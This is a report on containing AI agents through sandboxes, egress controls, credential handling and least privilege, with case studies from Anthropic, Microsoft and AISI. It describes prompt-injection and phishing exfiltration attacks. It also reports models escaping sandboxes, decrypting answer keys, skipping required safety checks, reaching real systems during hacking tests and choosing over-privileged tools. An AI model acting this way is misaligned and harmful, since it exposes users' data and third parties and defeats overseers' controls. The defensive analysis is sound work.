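# Architectural containment of AI agents compared with AI control, sandboxing and agent governance

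## What can go wrong with an AI agent, and four ways of limiting the damage

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and credentials so that it can choose and take actions toward a goal. An agent can send an email, edit a file or change a customer record itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text for the reader to act on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier, engineers at the AI company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Developers there now grant that access routinely.

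The engineers split the risk of such a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing because more capable agents receive more access. Security engineers call this possible damage the blast radius, meaning the most damage a failed or hijacked component could do with the access it has.

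Four bodies of work address how to limit that damage: architectural containment, sandboxing, AI control and agent governance. They overlap a good deal, partly because they all draw on computer security research from the 1960s and 1970s.

### The parts of an agent system

The model at the centre of an AI agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file on its own. An ordinary program, called the agent loop, sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a tool request, the loop runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model will see next, and calls the model again. The loop repeats these steps until the output contains no tool request.

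The tools may search the web, run code or query a database. Connectors link the agent to outside services such as a mailbox or a document store, and many use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give the agent access to those services. Memory is text kept from one session to the next, such as saved notes and project instruction files. The execution environment is the machine, or the isolated part of a machine, where the agent's commands run.

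Larger systems contain several models. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a planner that forms intentions and an executor that carries them out. Either may pass subtasks to further agents. The chain starts with a principal, the person, organisation or program on whose authority the agents act. A coordinator assigns work to the other components and combines their results.

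Suppose an employee asks an agent to read a supplier's contract in a shared folder and email a summary to a colleague. The loop sends the employee's request to the model, which returns a request to open the contract. The loop, or a separate program beside it, checks this second request against the rules. If the rules allow it and the execution environment has access to the folder, the loop sends the contract's text to the model. The model now receives the supplier's words and the employee's words as text in the same stream.

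Next, the model drafts the summary and outputs a call to the email tool. The loop attaches a credential, which can stay hidden from the model. An egress control, a rule outside the agent that determines which network requests may leave, then allows or blocks the message. If it allows the message, the mail server accepts it because the credential is valid, and the colleague receives an email that can't be reliably retracted.

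It is possible to intervene at each of those steps, but a check on one step may miss the combined effect of several. Tallam's standard example is an agent that reads a confidential document and then writes to someone outside the company. The agent may have permission to do both, but together the two actions leak the document. The log is little help either. Anthropic's engineers note that after an attacker has steered an agent into sending data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

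### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers sort the dangers by source. The first is the user, who may direct the agent to do something harmful out of malice or carelessness, such as running a destructive command the user doesn't understand or skipping an annoying check.

A model can also cause harm by doing something that no one requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down, so this kind of harm does not simply decline as models improve.

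Outside attackers are the remaining source. They may break into the agent's software by conventional means or use prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The supplier in the example could have put a line in the contract telling the agent to forward the whole folder. A low success rate per attempt is weak protection against attackers who can keep trying. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and adapted each time.

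Real incidents do not always fit these categories. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from an attacker, but a careless user entered them. Anthropic's safeguards inside the model check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user appeared to want the credentials sent. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show how reliably that attack worked but give little evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general.

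The engineers judged that only limits on the environment would have worked: either a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach, or an egress control that blocked the transmission. Such limits work the same way whether the trouble starts with a user, a model or an attacker, but they don't prevent harm that the agent's permissions allow. For example, an agent with write access to a folder can still damage the files in it.

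### What computer security already had

Engineers faced a version of this problem when many users first shared one computer. In 1974, Saltzer drew up five design principles from work on Multics, an early multi-user system. Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts. Three of the eight recur throughout the work on agents.

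Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder supported the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it makes misuse of a privilege quicker to investigate, since fewer programs could have been responsible. Agents easily break the rule, as when the connectors Tallam describes give them access to an entire mailbox for a task that concerns a single thread.

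Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this to startup, recovery and shutdown, and they distrusted shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Their concern with startup still applies. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project containing a settings file written by an attacker. Claude Code read the file while starting up and ran the attacker's command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

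Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock instead of one. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. The same rule applies to an agent that is allowed to prepare a payment but not release it. The benefit depends on the keys being truly separate, and two copies of one model that read the same poisoned invoice may make the same mistake.

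Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, so that designers would look more closely wherever a design breaks one. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of the profession, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Proposals that depend on checking every action of an agent therefore rely on the principle with the weaker record in practice.

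Least privilege limits what a program may access, but not where the information goes afterwards. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program passed nothing to its owner. It lists several ways the program could leak the data: remembering it until the owner next called the program, writing it to a file, sending a message, or encoding a few bits in the bill for its services. The program could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program could read the signal from changes in speed. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody built for communication.

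Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson judged it impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. His workable alternative was to make confinement transitive, so that any program a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. For covert channels, he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might cap how much information the channels can carry.

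He observed that a program that leaks usually leaves no evidence, unlike one that does its job badly, which leaves wrong answers. This applies directly to agents. He also began from the requirement that a confined program have no memory between calls, but agent developers are moving away from this. Anthropic's engineers expect more of an agent's context to persist across sessions, and they warn that an injected instruction saved there will load again each time the agent starts.

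The remaining idea is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves the holder's right to use the object named on it. In the design that Dennis and Van Horn published in 1966, each computation held a list of capabilities and could use nothing outside the list. *Early Capability Architectures* describes how a computation could create an inferior one, copy chosen capabilities into the inferior's list with access rights it specified, and later delete them. An agent does much the same when it hands a subtask to another agent with fewer powers. Capabilities also help against what security researchers call the confused deputy, a program with wide authority that a less trusted caller tricks into using that authority on the caller's behalf. Tallam regards every agent acting for a chain of principals as a possible confused deputy, and would limit each one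 to the powers that everyone in its chain holds.

Tallam writes that only the application of these principles to agents is new. The same is true of most of what follows.

### Containment, sandboxing, control and governance

Architectural containment uses the structure of the system to limit the harm an agent can do, whatever the model intends. Designers divide work among components, give each one few powers, and cap the loss it can cause if it fails or turns hostile. Usage varies, and Anthropic's engineers mainly mean boundaries on the agent's environment. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in fields from telecoms to banking. From these it identifies architectural containment as a property of the system, separate from governance and human oversight, which it treats as properties of the organisation.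 The interviews show how practitioners divide up the problem, but not whether contained systems fail less often.

Containing an AI system limits the good it can do, and decision theorists have begun to model this trade-off. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), whether to delegate to an AI system depends on its values, its accuracy and its "reach", meaning the actions available to it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who does not know whether an AI shares the designer's aims and who can restrict both its discretion and its information. The best restrictions on information in their model are lopsided. For example, the designer might let the AI learn a lot about which patients a treatment will help but little about which patients it will harm. This protects against a misaligned system but loses the benefit an aligned one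 would have produced with the withheld information.

Sandboxing runs code in an isolated environment to limit which files, networks and programs the code can reach. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* gives the everyday examples of Claude Code, which works only with files in its assigned directory, and OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, which run each agent on a separate virtual machine in the cloud. The article rightly presents this as ordinary least privilege. A sandbox is one of the structures that containment uses, but it does not determine what the agent does with the access it still has.

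Researchers in AI control assume that a model may deliberately work against its operators, and study whether safeguards would still hold. A sandbox that stops accidents may fail against a model that is looking for gaps in it, so they test safeguards against a model playing the adversary. Many of these safeguards, such as limits on permissions, would be familiar to a security engineer.

Agent governance consists of the rules, standards and records that determine who may authorise an agent, who must supervise it and who is responsible for it. Anthropic's engineers treat it as a separate subject and refer readers to NIST, the US standards agency, for agent identity, to guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies led by Australia's, and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Tallam uses the term more broadly, to include software that decides whether to allow each action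 as an agent proposes it. That software is closer to permission control, although its audit trail serves governance directly.

### The Delegation Risk framework

The fullest statement of the containment position is Delegation Risk, a website of roughly 100,000 words with pages from 2025 and 2026. Its main author is Ozzie Gooen, who leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit working on forecasting, according to Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*. He wrote the site with substantial help from Claude.

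In the *Introduction* to Delegation Risk, Gooen mainly argues that safety can come from a system's architecture as well as from its components. Choosing trustworthy delegates may not scale, overseeing every action does not, and detecting a problem afterwards may be too late. A designer should therefore build a system in which no single delegate can cause a catastrophe, delegates cannot easily combine their powers, and people can recover from failures. Its operators may then not need to trust any one component completely.

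Delegation Risk's *Core Concepts* describes three methods for limiting the damage. The first is decomposition, which divides a task among several components with limited information and powers. The second is a set of rules that extend least privilege to what a component knows, what it remembers, whom it can contact and how long it can act unsupervised. The third is a risk budget, a cap on expected loss that the designer divides among the components using a formula that multiplies the probability of each harm by its cost.

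Delegation Risk's *Glossary* distinguishes accident risk, which comes from bugs and errors and generally falls as models improve, from defection risk, which comes from a system pursuing aims at odds with its principal's and may rise with capability. The case for structure rests partly on this distinction, because an operator who relies on better models alone could reduce accident risk while increasing defection risk.

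In Delegation Risk's *Relationship to Existing Approaches*, Gooen pairs the framework with AI control and hopes only that it might keep roughly human-level AI safe for about five years, long enough for that AI to help with harder problems. Gooen also concedes, in Delegation Risk's *FAQ & Common Objections*, that the core principle is defence in depth, the old practice of layering safeguards. The parts Gooen presents as new are the budgeting of expected harm, the rules for how trust passes along a chain of delegates, and the extra limits on memory and context. Delegation Risk's *AI Safety Frameworks Comparison* supports the point about budgets, since several of the other AI safety proposals it covers have no risk budget. It is harder to claim that the framework is new compared with least privilege and separation of privilege.

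Gooen acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Delegation Risk's *About This Site* says that the text took a few days to produce, that its numbers are illustrative, that the language model may have invented some details, and that all but one of the case studies are hypothetical. The introduction describes the application to AI as "largely untested at scale". Delegation Risk's *Empirical Tests and Validation* nonetheless lists exact results, including an experiment in which attackers succeeded in 34 of 100 attempts against a single agent and in 12 of 100 against a version split into three components. Gooen calls the benchmarks synthetic and supplies no data, code or description that would let anyone repeat them. Given the warning about invented details, these figures should not count as evidence. The framework is better read as a set of proposals, some of which other people have tested separately.

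### When a proposal adds something

With so much inherited material, a new name is a poor guide to whether a containment proposal contributes anything. Three questions are more useful.

One test of a measure is whether it covers a failure that nothing else covers. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox passes this test in the phishing exercise, because the safeguards inside the model had nothing unusual to detect. Allowing a summarising component only to read files is a good rule, but it fails the test because least privilege already required it.

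An old idea can be useful in a new way when it is applied at a different point in the system. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check each time a program tried to access an object. Tallam would add a check after the agent forms its plan and before it takes the first step, when the whole sequence of reading a confidential file and then writing to an outsider is visible.

**Is there evidence that a safeguard lowers risk when the others are already present?** Testing the safeguard on its own cannot answer this. Anthropic reports that an automatic reviewer in Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions. A second safeguard might also catch 83% when tested alone. If both miss the same actions, about 17% still get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. If their misses are independent, about 3% get through (0.17 × 0.17). If they never miss the same action, none do. Finding out which case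 is true requires running the whole system with and without the new safeguard.

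## Sandboxes and the boundary around a running agent

The two limits that would have stopped the phishing attack on Claude Code, a file boundary and an egress control, are both parts of a sandbox. Operating systems and cloud services have used most sandboxing mechanisms for years. The mechanisms that separate code more firmly from the rest of the machine are generally slower and require more effort.

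### How the isolation methods work

To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods control which system calls a program may make, or which kernel handles them.

Process restrictions are the lightest method. The program runs on the user's own machine, and the operating system refuses any request that breaks a set of rules. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Linux also has seccomp, a filter that blocks chosen system calls. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read files, but they can write only inside the project folder and can't use the network. A stray command can therefore read a password file elsewhere on the disk unless someone adds a rule against it. If it does read the file, only the network block stops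 it from sending the contents off the machine.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, but the agent's file tools, connectors and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) run directly on the host computer. To restrict those as well, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary.

Containers give a group of programs their own view of the files, the network and other running programs. They start quickly, and most developers already know how to use them. However, every container on a machine shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let code escape from any of them.

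gVisor deals with this weakness by placing a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts system calls, as Tangle's *Sandboxing and Safety*, a vendor's documentation, describes. An attacker has to defeat gVisor before reaching the real kernel. The extra step slows the code down, especially when it makes many system calls.

A virtual machine (VM) isolates an agent further by running a complete guest operating system with its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor keeps the guest separate from the host, with help from the processor. Starting and running a second operating system takes extra time and memory, although stripped-down "microVMs" have reduced this overhead a good deal. Firecracker, a microVM system that Amazon uses for its cloud services, starts in about 125 milliseconds and uses under 5 MiB of extra memory per machine, according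 to the online guide *Agent Sandboxing*.

Anthropic's guide to deploying agents rates the four methods. The ratings are the company's judgement and not the results of a benchmark.

| Method | What separates the code from the host | Strength | Performance cost | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Operating system rules, with a shared kernel | Good, with secure defaults | Very low | Low |
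| Containers | A separate view of files, programs and network, with a shared kernel | Depends on the setup | Low | Medium |
| gVisor | A second kernel that intercepts system calls | Excellent, if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machines | A separate guest kernel and a hypervisor | Excellent, if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

None of these methods determines what the sandbox should contain or connect to. That depends on three other choices, and most of the failures described below came from one of them.

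The designer first chooses the file mounts, which make folders on the host visible inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. If the software that enforces a mount checks a path before following such a link, a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. Mounts also limit the agent's usefulness, since it can't work on files that haven't been mounted.

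Egress control restricts an agent's outbound network connections. The strict version blocks every connection except those to approved destinations, which are kept on an allowlist. This stops the agent from sending data to an unknown server, but someone has to work out every service the job needs, such as the sites from which a coding agent downloads software packages, and keep the list up to date.

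Credentials can stay outside the sandbox. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the VM a single-session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's login. Because the user's credentials never enter the VM, code running there can't leak them, but it can still misuse the access the token grants.

The security engineer Ashley Kingscote sorts these measures into seven layers, from isolating the computation to monitoring it. A deployment's purpose determines how many of the measures it needs. In *Sandboxing and AI*, Kingscote (2026) suggests that an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a developer's machine, whereas tests of a model's hacking ability need a set of security systems working together.

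### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers described how they isolate three products. The designs differ mainly because the users do.

The chat service claude.ai sometimes answers a question by writing code and running it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The agent can therefore do little damage, but it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. The engineers were mostly protecting Anthropic's infrastructure from customers' code, and customers from one another. They focused their review on the parts they had built around gVisor, because other people had spent years attacking and repairing gVisor itself.

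Claude Code is much more exposed because a coding agent needs the developer's files, command line and network. At first it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon became less attentive to these requests, so Anthropic added the process restrictions described above, which cut the number of requests by 84%. The restrictions added safety with little loss of convenience, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval.

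That design still has one weakness, because a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without them.

Cowork's users are less likely than developers to know what a shell command does. Anthropic concluded that people who can't judge an exception shouldn't have to approve one, and that the boundary should be fixed. The first version therefore ran the entire agent, including the agent loop, inside a VM on the user's desktop. The only folders the VM could access on the computer were the one the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. No process outside the VM had the authority to grant an exception.

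This turned out to be too rigid. If the VM failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. The engineers moved the agent loop out of the VM and left only code execution inside. They also moved out the connectors that run on the user's computer. Inside the VM, these had been hard to audit, had broken when the VM was updated, and couldn't work with other programs on the computer, such as databases.

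Anthropic considers the effect of moving the loop minimal, because the VM still limits which files and networks any code the agent runs can reach. This argument is reasonable for code but doesn't cover the connectors. They now run like any other software on the computer, and an administrator has to decide which ones to trust.

Cowork also has layers within its boundary, made up of six main isolation mechanisms. Two are outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent took full control of the VM. The other four depend on the guest, so the engineers kept them simple.

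### How data got out anyway

All three products had standard components at the boundary, and Anthropic reports that those components held. The failures happened around them.

The project settings ran before the user had granted trust because the boundary took effect too late. Anthropic now waits to read those settings until the user has accepted the folder. Its engineers advise other developers to treat opening a project as suspiciously as a request from the internet.

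The phished employee's prompt encountered no file boundary or egress control. Staff later shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Someone outside Anthropic reported a leak from Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, so the egress control had to allow that destination. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The egress control allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

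Anthropic responded by placing a proxy, a program that relays and inspects network traffic, inside the VM. The proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry the VM's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or another program. However, code with full control of the VM might be able to tamper with the proxy.

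The last problem, which involved no attack, is that stronger isolation can weaken a company's existing defences. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an intrusion. On a computer running Cowork, this software can detect that a VM is running but can't inspect anything inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

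The engineers draw two lessons. The first is to treat each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, rather than as a safe place as they had before, because approving a domain also approves every function that anyone can reach through it. For instance, an agent given access to a code-sharing site to download one project may also be able to publish files and post messages there. The capability lists of the 1960s were more precise, because each entry named an object and the holder's rights over it.

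The second lesson is that custom parts were less reliable than hardened ones. The hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor held, but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written itself let the data through. The evidence comes from one company and a handful of incidents. It also somewhat favors the hardened parts, because an attacker who can send data through an approved domain has no reason to attack the hypervisor. Hardened isolation can fail too. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

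The lesson still helps developers decide where to spend review time. They can't simply avoid custom parts, because a standard hypervisor has no information about which uploads a customer wants. Anthropic's repair, for example, was another custom proxy.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft had to contain an agent with far more power over live systems, the Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can carry out any operation available through Azure's command-line tool.

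Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft describe how they rebuilt it in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (August 2026). Four failures prompted the work, none of them involving an attacker:

- The agent's access token for the code-hosting service GitHub expired during an early test. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse.
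- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It sent the picture, which was test data, to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- While investigating a fault, the agent found a credential in a customer's code. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in its memory, adding a reminder not to use it.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, it relied on a similar case in its memory and shut the machine down anyway.

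In the original design, the agent loop, the code the model wrote, the tools and the credentials were all on one machine. The model's code could therefore read the software that was supposed to govern it and use the machine's network. Mehta and Agarwal's team left the loop in a trusted environment and moved the model's code and tools into a separate microVM for each agent. They rejected containers because containers share the host's kernel. The agent can install packages and run any code inside the microVM, but a control outside it blocks all unapproved network traffic.

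The most distinctive part is how the design handles credentials. A tool inside the microVM requests a login in the normal way but receives a meaningless placeholder. The tool puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy outside the microVM checks it. If the check succeeds, the proxy inserts a real, short-lived credential and sends the request on. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. An agent with a placeholder for changing one GitHub project can't use it on another.

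The placeholder is much less useful to a thief than Cowork's session token, and the proxy that checks it is out of the agent's reach. The proxy also addresses part of Anthropic's first lesson, because it approves a particular operation at a destination instead of everything the destination offers. It wouldn't have prevented the Cowork leak by itself, because the attacker supplied their own key. To prevent that, the proxy must also reject credentials it didn't issue.

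These changes deal with the first two failures. The customer's credential is harder to handle because it arrived as ordinary data in a file the agent had good reason to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises.

The shutdown is a different sort of problem, since the agent stole and leaked nothing and used a path that was open to it. For now, the agent can read without asking, but a person must approve any change, and it can't delete anything. Mehta and Agarwal want to let safe changes through automatically, so they are building a separate guard that scores each action by the operation, its target and the quality of the evidence behind it. They describe this as the least settled part of the design.

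The article also mentions gaps that were closed only recently. The agent could still perform a blocked action through a different tool, and a connector could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, without anyone being alerted. The article gives no failure rates from before and after the rebuild, so it supports the reasoning behind each boundary better than any claim about how much safer the agent became.

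### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious failures of 2026 happened during tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Testers usually place a model in a simulated network and ask it to retrieve a protected piece of data. They turn off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do, which leaves only the environment to prevent harm.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and traced the three incidents to six of them. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

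The missing boundary was egress control, so the models did not need to break out of anything. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have revealed the problem sooner. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In a further assessment in September, Anthropic added an incident from January 2026 that its first search had missed. It involved the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

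In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But in its September assessment, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

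Anthropic nonetheless believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two explanations are compatible, because a model's training affects how often it attempts something harmful, and the boundary affects whether the attempt reaches anyone. In another Anthropic experiment, a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. An egress control doesn't use the reasoning, so mistaken or misleading reasoning has no effect on it.

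Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testing partners to run these tests without internet access by default, keep keys outside the environment and verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, before a series of tests, and to monitor each run live and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

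The new rules also change the prompts. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a flaw in the sandbox allows access, the second sentence is false and may mislead the model about its environment. The instruction would still apply.

A separate incident shows that a working sandbox is not always enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, some directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

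AISI had isolated the agents in virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. But AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under realistic conditions, and they took their unsanctioned actions through that connection. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation itself, but its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

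AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it credits this partly to vigilant people outside the institute, one of whom refused the most serious attempt. It is now adding finer network controls and requiring its testers to justify any internet access. Separate virtual machines also can't keep agents apart if all of them can write to the same place outside. In AISI's runs, one agent left messages and materials on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

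Less serious cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Many agents are useful only because they can reach the web, so this solution suits tests better than products.

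### What containment needs beyond a sandbox

Architectural containment requires a sandbox. A design may specify that the component summarising a contract has no network access and can't contact the component that sends email, but some mechanism outside the model has to enforce those restrictions. The Delegation Risk framework's limits on what a component knows, remembers and contacts all need such enforcement. Security engineers already use these mechanisms, and containment proposals add nothing to them.

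A sandbox is also not enough for containment on its own, because it applies rules about access, and the same access often serves both good and bad purposes. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to work, and an attacker used that connection to take files. The Azure agent needs permission to shut down machines, and it used that permission on a machine whose safety checks were incomplete. In the earlier example of the supplier's contract, the email tool must be able to send a summary to a colleague, and the network request looks much the same if the summary is wrong or contains a confidential clause.

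Finer rules reduce the problem. Anthropic's repaired proxy checks whose account an upload goes to, and Microsoft's placeholders are tied to one operation. But each refinement needs information about the task that the isolation technology doesn't have, such as who asked for the action, what it is meant to achieve and how much harm a mistake would do. Someone has to supply those judgements before the sandbox can enforce them, and even the narrowest rule will allow an action that the job requires.

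## Granting only the permissions a task needs

Microsoft's proxy can tie a placeholder credential to one operation, but someone first has to decide which operations the agent may perform. Least privilege means allowing only those the job requires. An agent's job changes with every request, but most organisations set its permissions once, in advance.

### Why agents receive too much access

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a classic personal access token, a key that carries one broad permission for all of the user's repositories. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, for use on every repository open to the user. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

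If a token allows more than the task needs, an attacker can exploit the extra permissions. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A fine-grained GitHub token that allowed only reading from the public repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. A broad token saves the user from issuing a new one each time.

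Excess permissions were a problem in software before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts for jobs such as testing software), 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. A company can start an agent with narrow permissions and have it ask for more, but people tend to agree to whatever it asks. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests.

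Sometimes a user can't grant an agent only the permissions a task needs. Many websites use a standard called OAuth to let a program act on a user's account, and OAuth permissions specify a type of action without its details. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sending $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so a user who agrees authorises a transfer of any amount to anyone. Finer permissions, such as one for transfers up to $500, don't solve this, because a permission written in advance can't specify an amount that depends on something the agent hasn't looked up yet, such as a quarter of the user's balance.

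### What agents do with the extra access

Agents also use permissions they don't need when no attacker is involved. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had modest permissions, while the other three had broader access, made wider changes or skipped a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel form or bypass the checks by writing directly to the employee database.

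The first call to each modest tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The agent had up to five turns in total to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent called a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and tool failures caused much of it. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after one less powerful tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

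Ordinary safety training didn't stop models from choosing tools with more privileges than a task needed. One such method cut a measure of harmful behaviour in Ministral-8B from 67.4% to 10.5%, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model can evidently learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to choose lower-privilege tools for harmless tasks.

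In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models, seven of them from the original study. They also counted every use of a powerful tool, including uses after all three modest tools had failed once. A second call to any modest tool would have worked, so the agent never needed a powerful one.

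| Model | Over-privileged choices, original study | Over-privileged choices, rerun | Any use of a powerful tool, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

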